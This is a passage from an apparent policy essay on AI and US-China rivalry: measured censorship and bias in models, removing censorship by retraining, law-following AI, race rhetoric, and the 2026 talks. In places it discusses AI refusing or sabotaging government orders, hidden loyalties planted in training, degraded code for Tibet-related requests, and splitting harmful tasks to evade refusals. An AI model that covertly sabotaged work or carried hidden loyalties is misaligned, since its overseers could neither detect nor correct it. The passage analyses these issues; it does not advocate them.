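An American company can ignore the order if it doesn't sell to the government, and can challenge it in court, while a Chinese company can't offer the public a chatbot without accepting the party's limits. But the American order also uses state power to influence what models say, and an administration that decides which opinions count as dogma isn't being neutral. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) warn in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* that rules demanding neutrality are open to political abuse, because nobody can define neutrality without taking a political position. A company that uses one model for all its customers might also change that model for everyone to keep its federal contracts.

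### Do models reflect their makers?

Buyl and colleagues wanted to measure models' political leanings without asking for opinions, since small changes in wording can alter a model's answer to an opinion question. They asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures, in as many of the six official UN languages as each model supported. In a new conversation, each model then rated how favourably its own description portrayed the figure, on a five-point scale.

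American models writing in English described Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favorably than Chinese models writing in Chinese did, while the Chinese models described Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders more favorably. These two groups differ in both country and language, but Buyl and colleagues also found differences when they grouped the answers by language alone and by region alone.

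The study also found large differences within each country. Google's Gemini favoured people associated with progressive causes, while xAI's Grok was more favourable to supporters of national sovereignty. Baidu's model leaned towards Chinese government positions more than Alibaba's did, perhaps because Alibaba wants foreign customers. So the company matters as well as the country. The study is limited because Western figures are over-represented, each model graded its own answers, and the researchers didn't investigate what caused the differences.

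Pan and Xu looked more directly for censorship. They asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, usually in 100 separate conversations each. The questions came from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and events that Chinese censors had removed from social media. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No model from outside China refused more than 3% of the time.

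Some answers were worse than refusals because they were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in a Chinese prison, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. DeepSeek gave completely inaccurate answers about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the foreign models. Models from other Chinese companies did better than DeepSeek. DeepSeek also refused to give travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao.

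Censored training text can't explain all of this. If it did, Chinese models should answer much more freely in English, but switching languages made less difference than switching between Chinese and foreign models. The gap was also much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so lower capability can't fully explain it either. ChatGLM, which refused least, came out before the Measures took effect, though its academic origins might also explain its low refusal rate. Pan and Xu say they haven't proved that regulation caused the refusals, but it is the most likely explanation for most of the gap.

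### A narrow restriction or an authoritarian outlook?

A model that won't discuss Liu Xiaobo doesn't necessarily favour dictatorship. *Democratic or Authoritarian?* (Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues, 2025) tested for a broader preference by asking eight models 39 questions about the current leader of each of 197 countries, such as whether the model approved of the leader's handling of the economy. It scored the answers from −1 (unfavourable) to +1 (favourable). The table gives the average score for democratic leaders minus the average for authoritarian ones, so a higher number means a stronger preference for democratic leaders.

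| Model | Country | Asked in English | Asked in Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | United States | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | United States | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | United States | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | United States | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Grok 3 Beta | United States | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek V3 | China | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3-235B | China | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Ministral-8B | France | 0.19 | 0.04 |

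Every model preferred democratic leaders in both languages. In English, the two Chinese models had a stronger preference than four of the five American ones. In Mandarin, the preference shrank for six of the eight models, and the French model had the weakest preference. The figures for Claude and Grok are less reliable because those models often refused to answer.

Two other tests gave similar results. When the models rated statements from a 1950 questionnaire on authoritarian attitudes, Meta's Llama scored highest, answering in Mandarin. When the researchers asked for role models of 222 nationalities, 33% of the political figures DeepSeek named in English were authoritarian, the lowest share of any model. In Mandarin its share rose to 43%, close to the average of 42%.

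Pan and Xu found that the country where a model was built affected its answers more than the language of the question did, while Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found roughly the opposite. Much of the difference comes from the questions they asked. Pan and Xu chose topics that Chinese censors care about, while Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues asked about obedience, honour and leaders from around the world. Together, the results suggest that Chinese developers restrict what their models say about certain subjects but don't give them a generally authoritarian outlook, which makes sense if the developers' aim is to pass an audit.

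The American government's tests fit this reading. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. The underlying rates are fairly low, though. DeepSeek V3.1 matched party talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

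In a later test with more questions, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found that a model from the Chinese company Moonshot agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the DeepSeek results as proof that "American AI dominates", so independent studies are valuable. One such study, *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025), tested 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models and found refusals or omissions in all three groups, mostly on subjects that matter to each company's home audience.

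Censorship may also be getting harder to notice as models move from refusing questions to giving incomplete or altered answers, which users have less reason to check elsewhere. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found that DeepSeek seldom refused outright but often left out facts or replaced them with official language. On sensitive subjects, its visible reasoning sometimes differed from its final answer. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) describes a similar shift away from refusing in Chinese models that interpret images.

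### Answers are not actions

None of these studies shows what a model would do with power. A model that repeats the party line on Taiwan might still refuse to help the police find protesters, and one that praises free assembly might write software to track them if the request called it "crowd analytics". People also say one thing and do another, but they usually have a record of past behaviour to check.

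In *Hawkish AI?*, Reynolds, Jensen and Atalan came a little closer to testing decisions. They asked DeepSeek to choose responses to over 400 international crises, and its choices resembled those of other models that tend to escalate. But it was still answering questions about imaginary crises, and the result doesn't show whether Chinese politics influenced its choices.

In 2025 the security company CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1 by asking it to write software. It found serious security flaws in 19% of the results when the request mentioned nothing political, and in about 27% when the request was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike suggested that the increase might be a side effect of training the model to react badly to certain words. It didn't conclude that anyone had ordered DeepSeek to sabotage Tibetans. If CrowdStrike's suggestion is right, political training can change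 a model's behaviour in ways that nobody planned, which is closer to misalignment than to faithful service to the Chinese Communist Party.

A better test would give Chinese and American models the same tools and the same disguised order to track protesters, then compare what they did. Researchers would also need to repeat the test with each new generation of models, since most of these measurements cover models from 2023 to 2025.

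### Can a new owner change a model's values?

When DeepSeek released R1 as an open-weight model in January 2025, anyone could try to remove its censorship. The American company Perplexity collected 40,000 questions on about 300 censored topics and trained the model to answer them, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*. It named the result *R1 1776*, after the year of the Declaration of Independence. Perplexity reports that its version answered sensitive questions and still reasoned as well as the original, but it ran the tests itself and hasn't said where the new answers came from.

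Other groups found the parts of R1 most closely linked to censorship and changed or removed them. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) concludes that the censorship went deeper than a surface layer over a neutral model but was not permanent.

Censorship may not spread easily to new models either. In *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, Albergotti (July 2026) reported an experiment by CTGT, a San Francisco company. To make a small model good at finance, CTGT trained it on answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash. DeepSeek's model answered that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, but the new model answered that China had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

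CTGT tested only one pair of models, on 152 pairs of questions, and it sells customised models to companies. Earlier evidence is mixed. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested models on Taiwan's status, cites research finding that R1's censorship passes to models trained on its answers. *R1dacted* (2025) found only limited censorship in the smaller models that DeepSeek made this way. Whether a new model picks up the censorship probably depends largely on which answers it is trained on. A model trained on answers about options pricing should be less likely to repeat DeepSeek's position on Taiwan than one trained on answers about Taiwan.

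If Perplexity can remove the party's values from a Chinese model, a Chinese ministry can remove liberal values from an American one whose weights it has downloaded or stolen. It could also train away any refusals to help track protesters. A model's values therefore last only as long as whoever controls the weights wants them to. Keeping the weights secret helps prevent such changes, but then outsiders can't correct the model's politics themselves.

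### Training an AI to refuse

An AI that keeps its values might protect people from its own government. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for Claude that describes how the model should behave and is used to train it. It tells Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. To judge whether a bid for power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether the process is fair, whether the people involved act openly, and whether courts and the press can hold them to account. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, rules out helping with persecution or mass surveillance.

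These documents describe what the developers want, and training may not achieve it. In the jailbreak test that DeepSeek did so badly on, the American models still complied with 8% of the malicious requests. A minister's staff could try many wordings, or split the job into innocent-looking parts, asking one copy to count faces and another to match photographs. A developer with a hidden loyalty could publish an admirable constitution and train the model differently. Anthropic's constitution also covers only its general-access models, and the company says it has specialised models that don't fully fit it.

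An AI system could also refuse orders because they are illegal. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should design AI agents to obey human laws. In Lawfare, they argue that agents in high-stakes government jobs should refuse to break a core set of laws, including constitutional and criminal law. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which are completely loyal to the person or organisation they work for and will break the law for them.

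*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that the law already expects human agents, such as employees and lawyers, to obey it whatever their employers or clients want. Otherwise a company could profit from crimes by having its staff commit them.

The law has some advantages over a company's idea of morality, according to LawAI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*. Constitutions and statutes are public, they tend to be more precise than moral rules, and courts can settle disagreements about what they mean. Voters can also change them, but have no vote on a company's constitution for its model.

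But a law-following AI would follow bad laws as well as good ones. A reader of *Law-Following AI 3*, a forum post on the same idea, objected that such a system in the 1940s would have handed Jews over to the Nazis. In the case of the protesters, an AI that follows American law might refuse to read private messages without a warrant, while one that follows Chinese law would probably do as the police asked. Regime type therefore matters a great deal for a law-following AI, because the legal limits on the state determine what the AI will refuse to do.

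An AI that obeys the law might also do harm that the law never anticipated. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some actions are harmless when a person does them but harmful when an AI does them at great speed or scale. A police officer might recognise a few faces in a public square, but an AI that recognised every face in every square would end anonymous protest, perhaps without breaking any law. Many crimes also require intent, which is hard to attribute to a machine.

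### Should an AI be able to refuse an elected government?

An AI that refuses its government's orders could itself weaken democracy. The Pentagon has objected to letting an unelected company limit what the armed forces do. That objection would be much stronger if the army and civil service ran on AI, because refusals could then stop a government from carrying out its promises.

Human soldiers and officials refuse orders too, but they decide separately. If one colonel wrongly concludes that an order is illegal, another can carry it out, but if a million copies of one model make the same mistake, the whole army stops at once. An enemy could exploit this by feeding the model false evidence that the president had seized power illegally. If two people claimed the presidency after a disputed election, the model might effectively choose between them.

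An AI trained to follow every order from the government would avoid these problems, but it would also obey orders to help with a coup. O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal is a reasonable compromise because the AI would refuse only orders that break the law, which elected legislators can change and judges can interpret. Buying models from several suppliers might protect against hidden loyalties and would also keep one model's mistake from disabling every system, though the courts might still rule too slowly in a crisis.

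What the AI does after it refuses also matters. Anthropic's constitution lets Claude decline a task openly, as a conscientious objector would, but tells it not to lie, sabotage its work or resist being switched off or retrained. A government can overcome an open refusal by changing the law or assigning people to do the work, but it might not discover secret sabotage. An AI willing to fight its government over its values would be very hard to tell from a misaligned one, and if its values were wrong, nobody could correct them.

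This restraint protects a democracy from its AI, but protects it less against a would-be dictator. If Claude refuses a minister's request for a list of protesters but then lets him retrain it, he may have the list a few weeks later. The refusal gains some time and perhaps leaves a record. A judge, a journalist or an opposition party can use that time to stop him in a democracy, but an autocracy may have nobody who can.

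## Is China racing, and does talk of a race create one?

The case for racing usually starts from the belief that China is already racing. Chinese leaders plainly want a strong AI industry, their own supply of chips and more capable armed forces. There is much less evidence that they are trying to build superintelligence before anyone else. Some critics of the argument for a democratic lead add that talk of a race could help start one, because each government would then treat the other's precautions as attempts to win.

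### What Chinese policy aims at

China's main AI policy is now the AI+ initiative, which the State Council published in August 2025. It sets targets for the "penetration rate" of AI agents and AI-equipped devices of above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030, in fields including industry, science, public services and government. These targets are for adoption, so a laboratory that trains a much more capable model doesn't help to meet them until people use it. By contrast, the Manhattan Project that the US-China Commission proposed in 2024 was meant to reach a certain level of AI ability first.

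The drive for self-sufficiency in chips looks more like a race. Xi Jinping said in 2016 that dependence on others for core technology was China's greatest hidden danger. A national investment fund for chips raised about 139 billion yuan in its first round in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. In October 2025, the Party's leaders called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in chips and several other technologies, including machine tools and basic software. Foreigners already make most of these and could refuse to sell them to China, so the government is mainly trying to catch up.

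China's armed forces want AI too. The country's 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent warfare" was on the horizon. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says the Chinese military has tried to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents can. Other armies have good reason to worry about that, but software that helps a commander choose targets sooner can fall far short of AGI.

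Official statements on AGI are rare and hard to interpret. In April 2023, the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng* and to preventing its risks. The phrase is the usual Chinese translation of "artificial general intelligence", but it can also mean "general-purpose AI", which would describe an ordinary chatbot. Chinese officials have been clearer about the danger. A national standards committee's 2024 safety framework mentions the risk that AI might copy itself, seek power and try to take control from humans. On 19 November 2026, Xi told President Trump that the two countries should ensure AI "always remains under human control", according to the Party-owned newspaper Global Times in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

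### What the laboratories say they are building

Some heads of Chinese companies are much more direct about AGI than their government. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that AGI was his company's goal and that its problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. In September 2025, Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, called AGI only a starting point and said, in language similar to Sam Altman's, that the ultimate aim was a superintelligence that could improve itself.

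Wu was speaking at a conference for customers, and such ambitions also please investors. Chinese engineers have sounded less confident. In January 2026, Lin Junyang, who then led development of Alibaba's Qwen models, said a Chinese company had at most a 20% chance of overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years. He explained that American companies could devote huge amounts of compute to research, while Chinese companies used most of theirs to serve customers.

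At least one prominent Chinese scientist has called for a state AGI project. In 2023 Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, proposed that the government give AGI the same importance as "two bombs, one satellite", the programme that produced China's first nuclear weapons and satellite. That was more than a year before the American commissioners made their similar proposal for a Manhattan Project. The government supports Zhu's institute, but its AI+ initiative looks nothing like the crash programme he proposed.

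### Does this amount to a race to superintelligence?

Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, goes further in "The Most Dangerous Fiction", arguing that people who describe a Chinese sprint for superintelligence are claiming much more than the evidence supports. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, subtitled a 2025 essay "no winners, many losers in U.S.-China AI race". His firm advises international companies, many of which would prefer fewer trade restrictions.

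Others think China is pursuing AGI seriously. The US-China Commission assumed that China was a competitor when it called for a race. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of Georgetown University have argued that Americans overlook some of China's work on AGI because they count chips and large language models, while some Chinese institutes work on robots and on software modelled on the brain. If these methods needed much less compute, export controls would do little to stop them. So far, however, the most capable Chinese systems, like the American ones, are large language models.

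China could also be hiding a project. In 2021, American researchers using commercial satellite pictures found about 300 new, unannounced missile silos in the deserts of northern China. A large data centre is as hard to hide as a field of silos, but satellite pictures can't show what its chips are computing. China's small supply of chips is better evidence against a secret sprint, because a government determined to reach superintelligence first would probably move chips from chatbots and shopping apps to one or two projects. There is no public sign that Beijing has done this.

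The evidence fits a Chinese government that wants widespread use of AI and independence from foreign suppliers, and that lets its companies pursue AGI as far as their chips allow. This doesn't refute the democratic-lead argument, which requires only that an autocracy could be first. If DeepSeek built AGI for its own reasons, the Party could still take control of it. But China's priorities matter for a pause, because a China that follows the American frontier and cares mostly about adoption is less likely to overtake a cautious United States than one already developing AI as fast as it can. Its leaders could still change their minds if they thought AGI was close.

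### How China answers the argument about regimes

Chinese officials reject the division between democracies and autocracies on which the argument for a democratic lead depends. In December 2021, days before President Biden's Summit for Democracy, the State Council published a white paper called "China: Democracy That Works". It described China's system as a "whole-process people's democracy", in which the Party consults the public continually instead of competing for its votes. That description is unlikely to persuade anyone who thinks voters in a democracy must be able to remove their rulers.

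The Chinese government has a better argument about equal rights. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, it said that every country may develop AI whatever its social system, and opposed "drawing ideological lines" or forming exclusive groups to hold others back. This appeals to governments in poorer countries, which might otherwise have to wait to be invited into a coalition. It also suits China, which is behind and can't buy the best chips.

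On 13 November 2026, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, told American visitors in Beijing that China was not the United States and would not become another one, according to *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026), a report from Vietnam's state radio, VOV. He also asked both countries not to treat too many questions as matters of security. The first remark seems to be a promise that China won't seek American-style dominance. Such a promise is easy to make, and China's neighbours in the South China Sea have reason to doubt it.

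Chinese scholars tend to discuss American motives more than regime types. Fu Ying, a former deputy foreign minister now at Tsinghua University, complained at a 2025 AI summit in Paris that bad relations between China and the United States were making it harder to manage the risks. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports that Cui Fan, an economist in Beijing, thinks Washington wants to manage risks with China while keeping its technological advantage. That also fairly describes Amodei's position. But a scholar in Beijing couldn't safely publish the view that a Communist Party victory would be a disaster, so we can infer little about these scholars' beliefs from the fact that none of them says so.

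### How talk could create a race

"An AI Race for Strategic Advantage" (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) distinguishes three dangers. The winner of a race might misuse its power. Racing might make developers careless. And talk of a race could do harm even if nobody is racing yet, because people who believe in one have less patience for caution and open debate, and may begin to race themselves.

The last of these dangers depends on a sequence of events:

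1. Influential people in one country claim that a rival is racing for a decisive advantage.
2. Their government takes exceptional measures, such as export controls or a crash programme.
3. The rival's leaders interpret these measures as an attempt to hold their country down.
4. They respond with exceptional measures of their own.
5. People in the first country cite that response as proof that the claim was right all along.

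International relations scholars call part of this a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make another less secure. The claim in step 1 doesn't have to be true. Rendall and colleagues note that even an unjustified fear of a first strike might make states quick to shoot in a crisis.

Securitisation theory explains how calling something a threat can lead to exceptional measures. Air pollution kills far more people than terrorism does, but governments have detained people without trial to prevent terrorism and would never do so to reduce smog. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, who developed the theory in the 1990s, argued that an issue gets such treatment only if someone with authority presents it as a threat to survival and an audience accepts that claim, regardless of how large the danger is.

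The political scientist Nathan Sears applied this theory in 2023 to threats to humanity, from atomic weapons in the 1940s to climate change and AI. He found that the view that humanity is in danger and states must restrain themselves together usually competes with the view that the nation is in danger and must get ahead of its enemies. When the second view prevailed among the great powers, cooperation generally failed. It at least partly succeeded in addressing the ozone hole, biological weapons and the spread of nuclear weapons.

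Aschenbrenner's essays belong to the national kind. He uses the phrase "national security" 31 times in *Situational Awareness* and the word "humanity" six times, and he writes that "the United States must win". Counting words is crude, and it doesn't account for his chapter on the difficulty of controlling superintelligence. But his remedies follow the pattern Sears describes. He wants a government project, secrecy and a long lead, and he would leave any agreement with China until after the contest is decided.

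Sears's cases don't prove that talk of national survival causes cooperation to fail. Great powers that already distrust each other are likely to talk this way and to refuse to cooperate, so distrust could explain both. The partial successes he describes also came during the Cold War, between governments that considered each other mortal enemies. One of them, the Biological Weapons Convention, gives hawks an argument, because the Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

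Technology companies play an unusual role in step 1 because officials depend on them for information about what AI can do. In "When the Chips Are Down" (2026), Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim describe technology actors as "power brokers" in the US-China race. The companies don't all want the same policies. Anthropic cites China in support of tighter chip controls, Nvidia has cited it in support of selling chips there, and OpenAI has cited it to argue against copyright restrictions. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, in a 2026 essay quoted by Rendall and colleagues, calls for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". A politician who listened to all four companies would hear that the race with China is urgent.

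President Trump's choice of words could also cause misunderstanding. He dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and now calls all AI "super intelligence", or SI. After the Shenzhen meeting in November he said that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times. He seems to mean AI in general, but a Chinese planner who read the remark in translation could easily think he had announced a race to build machines far more capable than humans.

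### When the threat is what a country is

An ordinary rivalry is about conduct, which either side can change. If the United States objects to Chinese cyberattacks, China can stop them, and if China objects to a chip rule, Washington can withdraw it. The argument for a democratic lead is about China's form of government, so only the end of one-party rule, not better behavior, would remove the objection.

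Amodei's hope for an "eternal 1991" is particularly alarming from this point of view. Xi has repeatedly told Party members to study the Soviet collapse so they can avoid a similar one. Neither side in a trust dilemma will count on restraint from a government it thinks is trying to destroy it.

A belief about an opponent's nature also changes how people interpret evidence. The political scientist Ole Holsti studied this in John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state from 1953 to 1959, who thought the Soviet leaders were bad by nature. When they announced large cuts to their army in 1956, Dulles attributed the cuts to economic weakness rather than reduced hostility, and worried that the discharged soldiers would now make weapons. Someone with a similar view of China could interpret a Chinese pause in AI development as failure, a trick or a shortage of chips.

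Still, such beliefs don't rule out agreements. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in 1983, and in 1987 he signed a treaty with it that eliminated a whole class of missiles. But Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in between and begun to change the Soviet system, so this example partly supports the claim that the regime has to change first. Richard Nixon's visit to Mao in 1972 is a better counterexample, because China was then far more repressive than it is today.

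The records of recent American presidents don't clearly support the claim either. Biden often described world politics as a contest between democracies and autocracies, but his officials held talks with China about AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November he and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Trump rarely mentions China's form of government and calls Xi a friend, but he has reached similarly modest agreements on AI. Describing the rivalry as democracy against autocracy probably makes a serious bargain harder to reach, but it didn't prevent small ones under Biden.

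### Did the talk cause the competition?

Americans may talk about a race because AI is improving quickly, and China may invest in AI for the same reason. The talk and the competition would then appear together without either causing the other.

| Evidence | If talk and the measures it inspires cause the race | If rising capabilities cause both |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of Chinese programmes | They follow American speeches and restrictions | They follow technical breakthroughs |
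| Other countries | Those that nobody calls a rival invest much less | They invest heavily too |
| What China builds | It copies the programme that Americans say they need, or replaces what they deny it | It builds whatever the technology makes useful |
| When the talk softens | Competition eases | Competition continues |

Several facts suggest that countries pursue AI because of what it can do, more than because of talk of a race. China released its 2017 AI plan 16 months after AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go, and before most American talk of a race. France, South Korea and the Emirates have spent heavily on AI, although hardly anyone in Washington describes them as threats. Similarly, Stalin greatly expanded his atomic programme two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, in response to the bomb itself rather than to American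 rhetoric.

The loudest American talk of a race also produced no visible Chinese equivalent. The US-China Commission called for a Manhattan Project in November 2024, and the Trump administration published *Winning the Race* on 23 July 2025. Three days later, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI, and in August the State Council published its plan for AI adoption. Beijing may have started a secret project, but it responded publicly by competing for customers and diplomatic support.

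On chips, by contrast, the United States went beyond talk by imposing export controls in October 2022, and the steps that followed match the sequence well. In March 2023, Xi accused Western countries led by the United States of "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression". That summer, China began to restrict exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. In December 2024, it banned sales of both to the United States, one day after Washington announced new chip rules. The third round of the chip fund was 69% larger than the second, which had been 47% larger than the first.

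American supporters of the controls then cited China's response. Anthropic argues that smuggled servers and rented foreign data centres justify tighter rules. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department restricted the remote use of some advanced chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent describes a "paucity of orders" from China for Nvidia's H200 as Chinese companies try to build their own chips, though he thinks they are many years behind (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026).

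Even here, China's ambition predated the controls. Xi had complained about dependence six years earlier, and the chip fund was eight years old. The controls mostly changed what Chinese companies wanted. Before 2022, an AI company in Beijing had little reason to buy a Huawei chip when it could order a better one from Nvidia. Afterwards it needed a domestic supplier, so its interests matched the government's. If Liang and Lin are right that compute is their main problem, the controls have also slowed Chinese AI. American policy seems to have intensified a contest over chips while making it harder for China to compete for superintelligence.

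OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the controls took effect, so timing alone can't separate the effect of the controls from that of new technology. When the Politburo discussed AGI the following April, it could have been responding to either.

Leaders who see the sequence can sometimes refuse to continue it, and China doesn't always retaliate as fully as the sequence would require. Its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures after the rules of November 2026, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* describes a government trying to stop the escalation. Beijing had suspended its ban on selling the metals to the United States, a suspension due to expire later that month. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, advised Chinese negotiators to keep talking and not to restrict rare earths again, because new restrictions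 would wreck the trade truce.

### The missile gap

The best-documented case of a country racing an opponent that was not ahead is the "missile gap". After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, American intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviets might have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the fear by boasting that Soviet factories turned out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

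By September 1961, American spy satellites had photographed most of the possible Soviet launch sites, and the intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 missiles. The real number was probably four. The United States already had more, but Kennedy's government still deployed 1,000 new Minuteman missiles. In October 1961, a senior Pentagon official publicly described how far ahead the Americans were. Some historians think this humiliation was one reason Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba a year later. The Soviet Union then built so many that by about 1970 it had more intercontinental missiles than the United States.

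The episode shows that a false belief can contribute to an arms race, and that the race can continue after the belief is corrected. But American talk was only one cause. Khrushchev's bluff helped create the false belief, and Soviet generals wanted missiles anyway.

Americans are less likely to make an honest mistake about who is leading in AI than they were during the missile gap. Chinese engineers and American estimates both put China behind, and China isn't bluffing about being ahead. But a mistake about intentions would be harder to correct. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI can't be counted as planes and missiles can, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. Satellites settled the argument about Soviet missiles within about four years, but they can't do the same for AI.

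### Would silence have stopped China?

Defenders of the democratic-lead argument reply that China would have wanted powerful AI even if no American had ever mentioned a race. The history of China's AI plans and funds supports them. Liang founded DeepSeek because he wanted to build AGI, and anyone with an internet connection can see what American models do. If a Chinese victory would be a disaster, people in democracies also need to hear about it in time to protect their laboratories and decide what risks to accept.

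Few critics of race talk claim that China would have ignored AI without it, and Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument doesn't depend on that claim. Talk of a race does harm if it makes the competition faster, more secretive or harder to end. People can also warn about China without declaring a race. An American official could say that China is several months behind, that it steals model weights when it can, and that both countries could lose control of a badly made system. The official could still support export controls and good security without implying that whoever pauses first will lose for ever.

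It is uncertain how much the choice of words matters. Restrictions, thefts and new models have clearly affected what the two governments did, but speeches have had very few clear effects. A speech can still matter by making a restriction popular, and the Commission officially recommended its proposal to Congress within six months of Aschenbrenner's essays. If talk of a race causes one, it probably does so mainly by changing policy at home.

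### The talks of 2026

The two governments have begun to talk about AI again, after their 2024 meeting in Geneva. In September 2026, Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led a discussion of AI during trade negotiations in the United States. Chinese officials called it the first dialogue on AI under the trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

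After Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue and the State Council calls it the AI Dialogue. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and the State Council "in November".

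The incident channel will need a lot of work before it is useful. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Triolo said that each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents, and that the two must then agree on what is serious enough to pass on. He said a likely case would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September agreement might already be close to the most that relations would allow, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

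The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent described his aims in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and hoped to prevent misunderstandings, but he also said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. Trump said afterwards that they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but had not defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent reported a more specific understanding that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This goes further than the 2024 agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But VOA points out that it appears in no written statement from the meeting,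 and neither leader has explained what counts as involvement. The term could include an officer having ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation.

The delegations were due to meet again on 27 November, a date both governments had confirmed, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. It is unconfirmed whether they met. The presidents' conversation in Shenzhen arguably fulfilled the promise of another exchange by November, but they did not define "minimum", so they can't have settled how to test a model or when to report an accident.
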